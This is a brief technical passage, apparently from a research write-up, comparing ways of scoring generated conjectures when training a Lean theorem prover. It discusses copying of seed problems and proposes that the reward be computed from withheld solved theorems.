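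For large runs in Lean, gradient alignment looks the most practical, because it scores each conjecture separately and added almost no compute to a round. Training and testing takes too much compute to use on every batch, but it could still be used occasionally to check whether conjectures with high gradient scores improve the prover.

The first two approaches seem to conflict with SGS, where leaving the target out of the conjecturer's prompt hurt results the most. In the Lean experiment with gradient alignment, putting the seed in the prompt led to copying, and Sundaram and colleagues saw the same thing when they included sample questions in early tests.

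Distinguishing solved problems from unsolved ones largely removes the conflict. A copy of a solved seed can earn a high reward because it has an accepted proof, while a copy of an unsolved target earns nothing because the prover can't prove it. A system could therefore put unsolved targets in the prompt to guide the conjecturer, and compute the reward from the proofs of other theorems withheld from the conjecturer. None of these experiments did both.
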